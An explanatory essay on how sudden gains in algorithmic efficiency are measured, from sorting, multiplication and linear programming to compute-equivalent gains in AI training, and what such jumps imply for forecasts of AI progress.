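# Sudden gains in algorithmic efficiency and what they mean for forecasts of computing and AI progress

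## What algorithmic efficiency is and why forecasts depend on it

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list of names or finding the shortest route between two towns. Different algorithms can give the same answer but require enormously different amounts of computation. An algorithmic efficiency gain is a reduction in the computation needed to reach the same result, so a new program can produce the answer sooner on the same hardware. Many gains amount to a few per cent, but others have cut a calculation from years to minutes, and some of those surprised specialists in the field.

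Any forecast of what computers will be able to do, and when, depends on an assumption about these gains. The assumption matters most in artificial intelligence (AI), where better methods and bigger machines have advanced together and outsiders struggle to tell how much each has contributed to progress.

### Counting steps

Computer scientists compare algorithms by counting steps, since running time depends on the machine. A simple way to sort a list of names is to search the whole list for the name that comes first in the alphabet, then search the rest for the next name, and so on to the end. For n names, this takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 steps, or 0.5(n² + n). *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses this formula for a directory of 1,000 file names, for which it gives 500,500 steps.

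As n grows, the n² term becomes much larger than the other term, so by convention computer scientists drop the smaller term and the factor of one-half and keep only n². The result, called the asymptotic running time, describes how the number of steps grows with the problem size n, ignoring constant factors.

A cleverer method, merge sort, cuts the list in half again and again until only single names remain, then merges the pieces back together in order. A list of a million names allows about 20 rounds of halving, and each round of merging handles every name once. The total is about n log n steps, where log n (to base 2) is the number of halvings. For n = 1 million the two methods compare as follows:

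- n² is 10^12 steps, or about 17 minutes on a machine that does a billion steps a second.
- n log n is about 2 × 10^7 steps, or a fiftieth of a second on the same machine.

The better algorithm's advantage is a factor of about 50,000 for a list of a million names, but only about 100 for a thousand names and over 30 million for a billion. The size of an algorithmic gain therefore depends on the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson found the same pattern in nearest-neighbor search, the task of finding the stored item most similar to a given one. The accumulated improvement in that algorithm family (all the known algorithms that solve the same problem) is 15-fold for 100 items and roughly 4 million-fold for 100 million items.

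The gaps are widest when the old method takes exponential time, for example because it tries every possible combination of n items and so needs 2^n steps. With 100 items, that is about 10^30 steps, which would take a machine running a billion steps per second some 40 trillion years. A machine twice as fast could handle only one more item in the same time. An algorithm that needed n³ steps would finish the same 100 items in a thousandth of a second. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, an account of Sherry and Thompson's study for general readers, makes this its central contrast with hardware, since moving from exponential time to a fixed power of n makes it possible to solve problems that no faster chip could.

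### Why a better growth rate may not help in practice

The shorthand leaves out constant factors, which sometimes determine which method is faster. Suppose an old method takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000 × n log n, because each stage of the new method involves a lot of bookkeeping. On a list of 1,000 items, the new method is ten times slower. The two take the same number of steps at around 14,000 items, so the new method doesn't help a user whose lists never exceed a few thousand. At a million items, it is 50 times faster.

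In extreme cases, the crossing point is at a problem size larger than anyone will ever want to solve. Computer scientists call these impractical algorithms "galactic". The standard example is a series of methods for multiplying large tables of numbers, beginning with the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of any of them.

If such cases were common, asymptotic running times would badly overstate how much algorithms have improved. To test this, Sherry and Thompson used the original papers to reconstruct full step counts, including constants, for the first and last algorithm in 65% of their families. For problems of a million items, the improvement was nearly the same with constants as without them. This is only partly reassuring, because the families they could not reconstruct may well be the complicated ones, where large constants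 are most likely. They also scored an improvement as zero if the faster algorithm was still too slow to use. For example, cutting 2^(2n) steps to 2^n at n = 1 billion reduces the number of steps by a factor of 2 to the power of a billion, but the algorithm still will not finish on any computer.

### Measuring efficiency when there is no n

Modern AI systems do not fit this scheme well. Developers train a neural network on examples until it performs a task acceptably, and what counts as acceptable is a matter of degree. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI observed that deep learning looks for approximate solutions and has no clear measure of a problem's difficulty to use as n. They instead held the level of performance constant and measured how much computation training takes to reach it.

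Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule of thumb that training a language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training run in a data summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, was for xAI's Grok 4 and took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

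If a new method needs C/f(C) operations to match what the old method achieves with C operations, the size of the improvement is f(C), called the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function of C because some gains are larger for bigger training runs.

Suppose the old method reaches a certain test score with 10^24 FLOP and the new one reaches it with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a gain of 5. A developer can use the new method to reach the same score with a fifth of the computation. Or, if the gain is still 5 at the larger scale, the developer can use the full 10^24 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method. The run's effective compute is then 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is its training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain.

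Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) base their measurement on the second use of the gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They take the score of an improved model trained with compute C and estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match it. The gain is C′/C. They ran no experiments of their own but took the scores from other researchers' papers, and could often give only a lower bound. They measured the gain in compute because scores can't be compared across tests, or even between different parts of one test's scale. Hernandez and Brown give the example of accuracy rising from 89% to 94% and from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are gains of five points, but the first removes fewer than half of the errors and the second removes nearly all of them.

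The unit can overstate the value of an improvement. Davidson and colleagues point out that a gain of 5 on one test may be worth less than five times the training compute, because more compute tends to improve a model at everything, while teaching it to use a calculator improves its arithmetic.

### The three inputs to a forecast

Effective compute combines the effects of better chips, more spending on training, and better algorithms in one number by multiplying them. Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of its growth. Between 2012 and 2018, the training compute of the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold and algorithms for image recognition became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew by a factor of 300,000 × 25, or 7.5 million. They meant that scaling up the models of 2012 to perform like those of 2018, with no new ideas, would have taken 7.5 million times more computation.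 They called the estimate speculative because it applied an efficiency gain measured in image recognition to systems that did other things.

Progress in chips and spending can be tracked through prices, shipments and construction sites. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, and the cost of training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying the two implies that training compute grows slightly more than fivefold a year, which agrees with the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has recorded for leading language models since 2020. A separate Epoch AI analysis breaks down growth in training compute differently: faster chips contributed a factor of 1.41 a year, larger numbers of chips 1.69, and longer training runs 1.53.

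Neither of these inputs grows perfectly steadily. Chip performance per dollar was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But chipmakers announce new generations and their specifications in advance, and a data center that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion site, for instance, should reach more than twice the capacity of today's largest AI data center by January 2028. Investors can still lose confidence and cut budgets, but a forecaster in 2026 can already see a good part of 2028's hardware under construction.

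Nothing comparable exists for algorithms, because nobody can inspect an idea before someone has it. Even past progress is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method to how economists estimate technical progress, as the part of growth that isn't explained by more labor and capital. Researchers measure how much AI capabilities have risen, subtract what the extra training compute would have produced by itself, and credit the remainder to algorithms. Any error in either of the first two quantities ends up in the remainder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) traces much of the uncertainty in its estimates to a single parameter, the rate at which capability rises with training compute when the method stays the same. Developers also often keep their training compute secret, and tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything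 right.

The estimates therefore vary widely. Ho and colleagues fitted a curve to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* collects later estimates, whose error bars together run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The essay's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and with the caveat that the guess might be different on another day. The guess includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, because the method of the remainder cannot separate them.

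In a three-year projection of effective compute, almost all of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency gains. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be 125 times larger after three years. Epoch AI's range for that growth rate, four- to sixfold, gives a figure between 64 and 216, which is a tolerable spread. With fivefold compute growth, effective compute grows 1,000-fold if efficiency doubles each year, 125,000-fold if it improves by a factor of 10 a year, and nearly 16 million-fold if it improves by a factor of 50.

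Assumptions about algorithmic progress have already affected published forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, among the best-known attempts to date the arrival of human-level AI, originally gave a median of around 2050. According to the Epoch AI essay, Scott Alexander argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had set the rate of algorithmic progress too low. Later forecasts also depend on algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, models the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time as a function of A × C, where A is an algorithmic multiplier and C is training compute.

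Reducing all of this to one number has drawbacks. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists them but still uses a single number. The most important drawback here is that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for what AI systems can already do faster than they extend what any system can do. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, shows the difference. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute, but training it required BERT. A forecaster who counted that as a thirtyfold gain at the frontier would expect far too much progress.

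Gundlach and colleagues note that many forecasts of AI capabilities assume smooth gains, and Ho and colleagues built a constant exponential rate into their model. Such a model spreads any jump evenly over the years around it. Yet Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms, unlike hardware, improve in large, infrequent steps. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (*Science*, 2020), Leiserson and colleagues expected the gains available after the end of chip miniaturization to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

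Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a sudden tenfold gain in efficiency would be worth about 17 months of that growth. A gain as large as the one in the sorting example would be worth nearly seven years. A history of unexpected jumps could make forecasts of rapid AI advance more credible, because a smooth trend leaves out the next jump, or less credible, because the trend's pace may depend on past jumps that can't be counted on to happen again.

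## When a gain counts as sudden and when as surprising

Converting a gain into months or years of ordinary growth also measures how sudden it was. AI Impacts, a research project that searches the history of technology for clues to how abruptly AI might advance, sets out the calculation in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Its researchers define a discontinuity as a single step equal to many years of earlier progress on the same measure. They divide the progress made since the last data point by the average yearly progress up to that point, then subtract the years that actually passed. Because of the subtraction, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress in one step does not count as a discontinuity.

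Suppose a program that plans delivery routes, always running on the same computer, planned 100 routes an hour in both 1980 and 2000, and 200 in 2010. A new algorithm then raised this to 800 in 2012. Between 2000 and 2010 the program gained 10 routes an hour each year, so at that pace the extra 600 would have taken 60 years. They took two, so the discontinuity is 58 years.

That answer depends on the trend's starting point and shape. If the trend is exponential, for instance, the program's speed doubles every 10 years, as it did between 2000 and 2010, so the step from 200 to 800 is two more doublings, or 20 years of progress.

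| Assumed trend | Start of the trend | Progress in the step | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1980 | 180 years | 178 years |
| Linear | 2000 | 60 years | 58 years |
| Exponential | 1980 | 60 years | 58 years |
| Exponential | 2000 | 20 years | 18 years |

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the metric. The same program took 36 seconds per route in 2000, 18 in 2010 and 4.5 in 2012. A linear trend in seconds from 2000 falls by 1.8 a year, so the drop between 2010 and 2012 equals 7.5 years of progress. Subtracting the two years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 5.5 years, which is too small for AI Impacts to record. The same trend would also reach zero seconds per route in 2020. An exponential trend gives the same figures for routes per hour as for seconds per route, which is a good reason to prefer it for algorithms, where a gain is a ratio anyway. Nuño Sempere encountered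 this problem in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* with the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of a linear trend in travel time and 27.5 years ahead of a trend in its logarithm.

Choosing a metric for an algorithm includes choosing a problem size. If sorting had been getting twice as efficient every two years before merge sort, the new method would have equaled about 31 years of progress on a list of a million names and 13 years on a list of a thousand. The gain from the first transatlantic telegraph cable, of 1858, similarly depended on the length of the message. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

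### The Great Eastern

Among real cases, the assumed trend makes the most dramatic difference for the Great Eastern, a steamship launched in 1858. AI Impacts had no long data series for ships in general, so its *Historic trends in ship size* compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. If the warships' growth was exponential, the Great Eastern came 416 years early by cargo tonnage and 407 years early by displacement (the weight of water a hull pushes aside), but only 11 or 13 years early if their growth was hyperbolic.

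A hyperbola of this kind climbs ever more steeply and becomes infinite on a definite date. The researchers found that 1 divided by the cube of the warships' tonnage had fallen in nearly a straight line, which would reach zero, corresponding to a ship of infinite size, in about 1869. On this trend, ships of every size would have appeared by then, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most about 11 years ahead of the trend, however large it was.

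So the low figure is a result of how the curve was calculated, and is no evidence that shipbuilders expected a ship like the Great Eastern. The hyperbola fitted the earlier warships well but gave an absurd forecast. More than forty years passed before another ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length or gross tonnage.

Sempere gets 41 years for its length by counting forward to 1899, when a longer ship appeared. Counting forward avoids guessing the earlier trend, but it rarely works for algorithms. Once someone publishes a faster method, everybody else can copy it, and nobody learns how long they would have taken to match it on their own.

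### What AI Impacts found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends (38 in the article's summary). Ten events put at least one trend more than a century ahead of schedule and were "robust", meaning a researcher judged them clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier data. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor. Five more events were robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from the researchers' best guess of the trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy, short or patchy for the departure to mean much.

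AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, is among the cases without a robust discontinuity. It was a few years ahead of a trend based on two years of contest results. The only other software trend in the study was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. Grace notes that two AI trends are not very many. Neither isolates algorithmic efficiency, since faster hardware can also lower error rates and raise chess ratings. The study therefore offers a way to measure jumps in algorithms but almost no information about how often they happen.

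Measuring gains in years of progress also makes fast-moving fields look smooth. At the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, ten years of progress is 15 halvings, so a new method would have to cut training compute about 33,000-fold in one step to count as even a moderate discontinuity. In a field that improves by 2% a year, a 22% gain would be enough. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would be extraordinary for an AI company, but it equals only a little over two years of progress at the language-model rate.

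Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. For example, a steady doubling every month would transform any industry while staying exactly on trend. The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes fast progress from discontinuous progress.

### Sudden ideas and sudden performance

A new idea can come suddenly without immediately improving on the best existing performance. John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945 for a computer that nobody had yet built. Even when the machine exists, the first version of a new method is often worse than the mature method it will eventually replace. Engineers improve the new method gradually until it overtakes the old one, and at that point a graph of the best available performance bends upward instead of jumping. The delay between idea and improvement is usually shorter in software than in other fields, because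 programmers don't have to build a factory to use a working idea.

Performance can also jump without any new idea. If a company makes twenty small improvements in private and releases them together, outsiders see a sudden gain even though its staff saw gradual progress.

Grace is usually concerned with one system performing much better than the system before it, as she explains in a reply reproduced in another forum post, *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. In her view, an abrupt improvement partway through the training of a single model matters only if the finished model is far better than its predecessor.

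### A higher level or a faster rate

After a jump, a trend may continue at its old pace from a higher starting point (a level shift) or become steeper (a rate change). The difference matters a lot for forecasts. For example, if a program plans 200 routes an hour and improves by 10 a year, a one-off gain of 60 brings every later milestone forward by six years. If the yearly gain instead doubles to 20, a milestone ten years away arrives five years early, and one forty years away arrives twenty years early.

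High-temperature superconductors brought both a sudden jump and faster progress afterward. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and until 1986 the record for that temperature rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin (K) a year. In 1987 a ceramic called yttrium barium copper oxide raised the record from 35 K to 93 K. At the old pace, that 58 K gain would have taken about 141 years, so it counts as a 140-year discontinuity. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record then rose by 5.7 K a year.

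Grace noticed sharp changes of rate in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it. If it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow, though not necessarily for long. Sabine's Newsletter, a science news bulletin, reports that the record temperature for superconductivity at normal pressure stayed at 133 K for decades after 1993, until researchers in Texas reached 151 K. The land speed record was rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, then by 164 a year from around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. By AI Impacts' count, it then did not change for 27 years after 1970.

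When a jump first happens, a level shift looks the same as a rate change. AI Impacts' researchers keep the old trend after one unusually fast step and start a new one only after two in a row. That convention is sensible for historians, but a forecaster may have to decide after the first step whether the trend has changed.

### Thresholds

Some jumps in a record come from a steady trend elsewhere. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts measures this as a discontinuity of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean. But aircraft had been getting faster for years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the best liners in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead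 of the ships. No aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, when all the speed gained since 1903 entered the transatlantic record at once.

Grace gives a similar account of the intercontinental missile. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first to cross one was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Someone who had followed the progress of rockets could plausibly have predicted this.

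Algorithms face thresholds of this kind whenever people count problems solved instead of steps saved. If a calculation takes 1,000 days, a team is willing to wait one day, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year, the problem stays out of reach for nine years and the team solves it in the tenth. The number of solved problems jumps even though efficiency has stayed on trend. The jump matters to a code-breaker or a customer, but it gives no reason to expect efficiency to improve faster afterwards.

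### When experts are surprised

A graph of performance can show that a gain was sudden, but whether it was surprising depends on what people believed beforehand. The second working transatlantic cable, in 1866, counts as a discontinuity of 1,335 years. But the first had already carried messages for about a month in 1858, and investors had paid for the second hoping for this result.

In superconductors, the surprising result came a year before the largest jump. Physicists had apparently understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 K. In 1986, a material broke this limit by superconducting at 35 K. That was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, and Grace did not classify it as robust. The far larger jump came in 1987, after the supposed limit had already been broken. The evidence of surprise is also weaker than it looks, because AI Impacts takes the 30 K limit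 from modern teaching material that describes what physicists used to think.

A stricter criterion requires that someone competent in the field recorded a conjecture, estimate or probability before the gain, and that the gain contradicts it or falls far outside it. The record must concern the same problem and measure as the gain. "Nobody expected it" is not enough, since it may only mean that nobody had thought about the question.

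These records differ in what they can establish. A single faster algorithm disproves a conjecture that no algorithm can solve some problem in fewer than n² steps, but such a conjecture seldom comes with a level of confidence, and mathematicians sometimes propose one as a target for others to attack. If someone estimated that a calculation would take forty years, the error can be measured. Forecasters who give a probability are the most honest about their uncertainty, but a probability is the hardest of the three to judge from one case, because events to which a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should still happen one time in twenty.

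The record must come first because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Once a faster algorithm is in the textbooks, each of its steps seems natural, and specialists may sincerely remember having thought it likely. Stories of discovery can instead exaggerate the surprise, because a breakthrough that astonished the whole field makes a better story than one that half the field expected.

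Memorable cases are also a poor sample. AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples of abrupt progress, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. AI Impacts researchers also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. They found a large robust discontinuity in 32% of their trends. Because they had sought out abrupt cases, AI Impacts treats that figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even famous advances don't always produce a discontinuity. Penicillin, for example, produced none in American deaths from syphilis.

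Recorded expectations are subject to the same selection. A conjecture gets a paper and perhaps a headline when it is refuted, not when it survives another year. We therefore can't tell from a list of ten famous refutations whether the field had 12 conjectures on record or 200.

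## Faster algorithms that experts had not thought possible

### Multiplying numbers

In the autumn of 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, conjectured at a Moscow State University seminar that any method for multiplying two n-digit numbers needs at least about n² steps. The method taught in school takes that many because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, disproved the conjecture within a week.

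According to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, Kolmogorov reasoned that people had multiplied this way for some 4,000 years and would have found a better method by then if one existed. But before computers, hardly anyone needed to multiply numbers with hundreds of digits, so few people can have looked for one. Karatsuba (1995) recalled in *The complexity of computations* that he found one while trying to prove a lower limit on the number of steps, when the procedure he had chosen for the proof turned out to take fewer than n² steps.

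His account, written 35 years later, is the main source for the story of the seminar, but the journal's record confirms that Kolmogorov presented the resulting paper, Karatsuba and Ofman's *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (1962). Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* reports that Kolmogorov wrote the paper himself and that Karatsuba learned of it when the reprints arrived in the mail.

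To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with Karatsuba's method, split each number in half, into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The product is then

10,000 × (12 × 56) + 100 × (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) + (34 × 78).

This contains four half-size products, but three are enough:

- 12 × 56 = 672
- 34 × 78 = 2,652
- (12 + 34) × (56 + 78) = 46 × 134 = 6,164

The number 6,164 is the sum of all four half-size products, so subtracting 672 and 2,652 leaves the middle bracket, 2,840. The answer is 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

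Doing this once saves a quarter of the multiplications and adds only a few quick additions. The larger saving comes from repetition, since each half-size product can be split the same way, down to single digits. Doubling the length of the numbers then triples the work, rather than quadrupling it as in the school method. The number of steps grows as n^1.585, where n is the number of digits. According to Scientific American, multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million single-digit multiplications by the school method and fewer than 57,000 by Karatsuba's, a reduction of about 18 times. For million-digit numbers, the reduction is about 300 times.

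For short numbers, the splitting and adding take more time than they save. The programming language Python uses the school method up to about 630 digits and switches to Karatsuba's above that. A 2,048-bit number, a common size in encryption, has 617 digits, so Python still multiplies two of them by the school method, which is roughly the one a Sumerian scribe would have used.

### The fast Fourier transform

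The next large gain in multiplication came from a method for analyzing signals. A Fourier transform takes N measurements of a signal, such as samples of a sound recording, and calculates how strongly each frequency is present. Doing this directly takes about N² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) separates the even-numbered measurements from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results. Two half-length transforms take 2 × (N/2)² multiplications, or half of N², and repeated splitting reduces the total to about N log N. For a million measurements, this is a 50,000-fold gain, the same as merge sort offers over simple sorting.

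James Cooley and John Tukey published their fast Fourier transform algorithm in 1965. Laboratories already had computers and digitized recordings to run it on, so it spread within a few years, and medical scanners, radio equipment and audio compression now depend on it or related algorithms. The computers of 1965 were a hardware overhang, meaning installed computing power that a better algorithm could use immediately.

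The FFT probably changed practice more than any other algorithm discussed here, but no one seems to have claimed that N² was the limit. Carl Friedrich Gauss had already worked out the idea in the early nineteenth century to calculate the orbits of asteroids. With a dozen observations, splitting the calculation into groups of three and four reduces the number of multiplications from 144 to 84, which would hardly have seemed worth publishing. The method became much more valuable once machines could collect and process thousands of measurements.

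In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used the FFT to multiply whole numbers. Their method treats the digits of a number as the coefficients of a polynomial, so that 325 becomes 3x² + 2x + 5 with x = 10. Two polynomials are easy to multiply if you know their values at enough points, because you can multiply the values point by point. The FFT finds those values quickly and converts the result back into digits. According to the University of Seville, programs use this method today for numbers with hundreds of thousands of digits or more.

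David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method with a still better growth rate in 2019. For two million-digit numbers, ignoring constant factors, the step counts are as follows:

| Method | Growth | Steps for n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| School method | n² | 10^12 |
| Karatsuba (1960) | n^1.585 | 3 × 10^9 |
| Schönhage–Strassen (1971) | n log n log log n | 9 × 10^7 |
| Harvey–van der Hoeven (2019) | n log n | 2 × 10^7 |
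| Reading the digits | n | 10^6 |

The gains shrink from a factor of about 300 to nearly 40 to about 4. Any method must at least read the digits, so future methods can gain at most another factor of about 20 at this size. Popular problems run out of possible gains in this way, and most can have only one or two enormous jumps in their history.

The 2019 method is a "galactic" algorithm, meaning that it is faster only for numbers far longer than anyone multiplies. Scientific American reports that theorists widely suspect n log n to be the true limit, a position much like Kolmogorov's in 1960. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed that an AI model had found a very slightly faster method. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi relays the judgment that very few people would have predicted this and that the method is not practical.

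### Multiplying matrices

Strassen had already surprised specialists in 1969 with a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The textbook method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices and about n³ for two n×n matrices. Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven. A program can split each large matrix into four blocks, treat each block as a single number, and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. The number of steps then grows as n^2.81.

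Experts had some mathematical grounds for doubting that a faster method existed. In 1965 two Soviet mathematicians, Klyuyev and Kokovkin-Shcherbak, had proved that no method operating on whole rows and columns could beat Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving systems of linear equations. Their proof was correct, but it did not apply to methods that work on blocks, such as the one Strassen presented in *Gaussian Elimination is not Optimal*.

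The practical gain was modest. Each use of Strassen's method removes one multiplication in eight but raises the number of additions from four to 18, so a program that uses it three times saves at most a third of the work. The method also makes rounding errors somewhat worse. Some software uses it for large matrices, but much does not.

Later improvements have been purely theoretical. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 brought the exponent to about 2.3755, and by 2024 a long series of difficult papers had lowered it to about 2.3713. Even if constant factors were equal, this reduction would save only 6% of the operations needed to multiply matrices with a million rows and a million columns.

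Two claims from 2026 would be much larger steps in theory. In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed an exponent of 2, the lowest possible, since the answer contains n² numbers. In October OpenAI claimed 2.25, again with an AI model, and in November it claimed that no algorithm can go lower, which contradicts Sun's claim. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that proof-checking software has accepted part of OpenAI's argument, though a search in late November found no published assessment by outside mathematicians. The partial check makes OpenAI's claim better supported than Sun's. OpenAI's result will not make computers any faster for now, as NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* points out.

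### Linear programming

In linear programming, the experts' expectation was disproved five years before a useful faster algorithm appeared. The task is to find the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. A refinery, for example, might choose how much of each fuel to make, given its stocks of crude oil and the capacity of its equipment. The permitted plans form a solid with flat faces and one dimension for each quantity to choose. If there is a best plan, at least one lies at a corner.

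George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 moves from corner to corner, improving the plan each time. It worked very well on real problems. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n quantities on which a standard version visits all 2^n corners, or about 10^15 when n is 50. Specialists did not know whether any method could always finish in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the problem size.

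Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that an algorithm could solve linear programs in polynomial time. His ellipsoid method encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, and tests its center. If the center violates a constraint, the method discards the half on the wrong side, encloses what is left in a smaller ellipsoid, and repeats. The *New York Times* put the discovery on its front page, and some press reports wrongly suggested that it would also solve much harder problems.

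In practice the ellipsoid method was far slower than the simplex method. On a problem with 1,000 variables, each step is guaranteed to shrink the ellipsoid's volume by only about 0.05%, so halving the volume can take about 1,400 steps. On real problems the ellipsoid method tends to run about as slowly as this guarantee implies, while simplex runs far faster than its worst case.

In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs published a method that worked well both in theory and in practice. It moves through the interior of the solid toward the best corner. Its proven limit on the number of steps was better than Khachiyan's by a factor of about n^2.5 for n quantities, or roughly 30 million for 1,000. Bell Labs claimed that it ran 50 times faster than simplex, but others found this hard to confirm while the company kept the details of its program secret. Interior-point methods became standard tools,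 and the competition led programmers to improve simplex as well, so commercial solvers now offer both. The Soviet mathematician I. I. Dikin had published a closely related method in 1967 that hardly anyone noticed.

### Prime numbers and identical networks

Some celebrated results changed nothing for users, who already had a slightly less perfect method that worked well. In 2002, for example, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur found the first polynomial-time method that always determines whether a number is prime without relying on any unproved assumption.

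Few number theorists had thought a fast, deterministic primality test impossible. Gary Miller had shown in 1976 that one exists if a widely believed extension of the Riemann hypothesis is true. They were surprised that the proof without this assumption took only nine pages and that two of its authors had just finished their bachelor's degrees.

Software had long used the Miller–Rabin test, which makes random checks. Each check misses a composite number (one that is not prime) at most a quarter of the time, so 40 checks leave a chance of error below one in 10^24. Ignoring constant factors, 40 checks on a 1,000-bit number take around 4 × 10^10 elementary steps, while even an improved version of the 2002 method takes around 10^18. No one who needs a prime number would do that much extra computation to remove such a small chance of error. Neither method helps to find the factors of a composite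 number, the problem that matters for code-breaking.

László Babai's 2015 algorithm for graph isomorphism had even less practical effect. The problem is to decide whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Since 1983, the best proven upper limit had been roughly 2 to the power of √(n log n) steps for networks of n nodes. Babai's algorithm lowered this to roughly 2 to the power of (log n)³. Harald Helfgott later worked out the exponent of 3. He also found an error in the proof in January 2017, which Babai repaired within days.

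Babai's new limit is far lower than the old one for very large n. But at 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants, the old formula gives about 2^100 steps and the new one about 2^990. The new formula gives the smaller number only above about 6 million nodes, where both numbers have more than 3,000 digits and neither method would ever finish. Existing programs compare almost all networks that occur in practice within seconds, because the worst cases are rare and have to be specially constructed.

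### Flows and routes

In the 2020s, human researchers found faster algorithms for several old problems about networks. The maximum flow problem asks how much traffic, water or data can pass through a network from one point to another. For two decades, the best general methods for sparse networks took roughly m^1.5 steps, where m is the number of links. In 2022, Li Chen and five colleagues found a method whose number of steps grows only slightly faster than m. Daniel Spielman of Yale, who had worked on the problem, told *Quanta Magazine* that he had been inclined to believe no algorithm this good existed. He said this after the discovery, but hindsight usually makes people claim they had expected a result. Everyday programs still rely on older methods.

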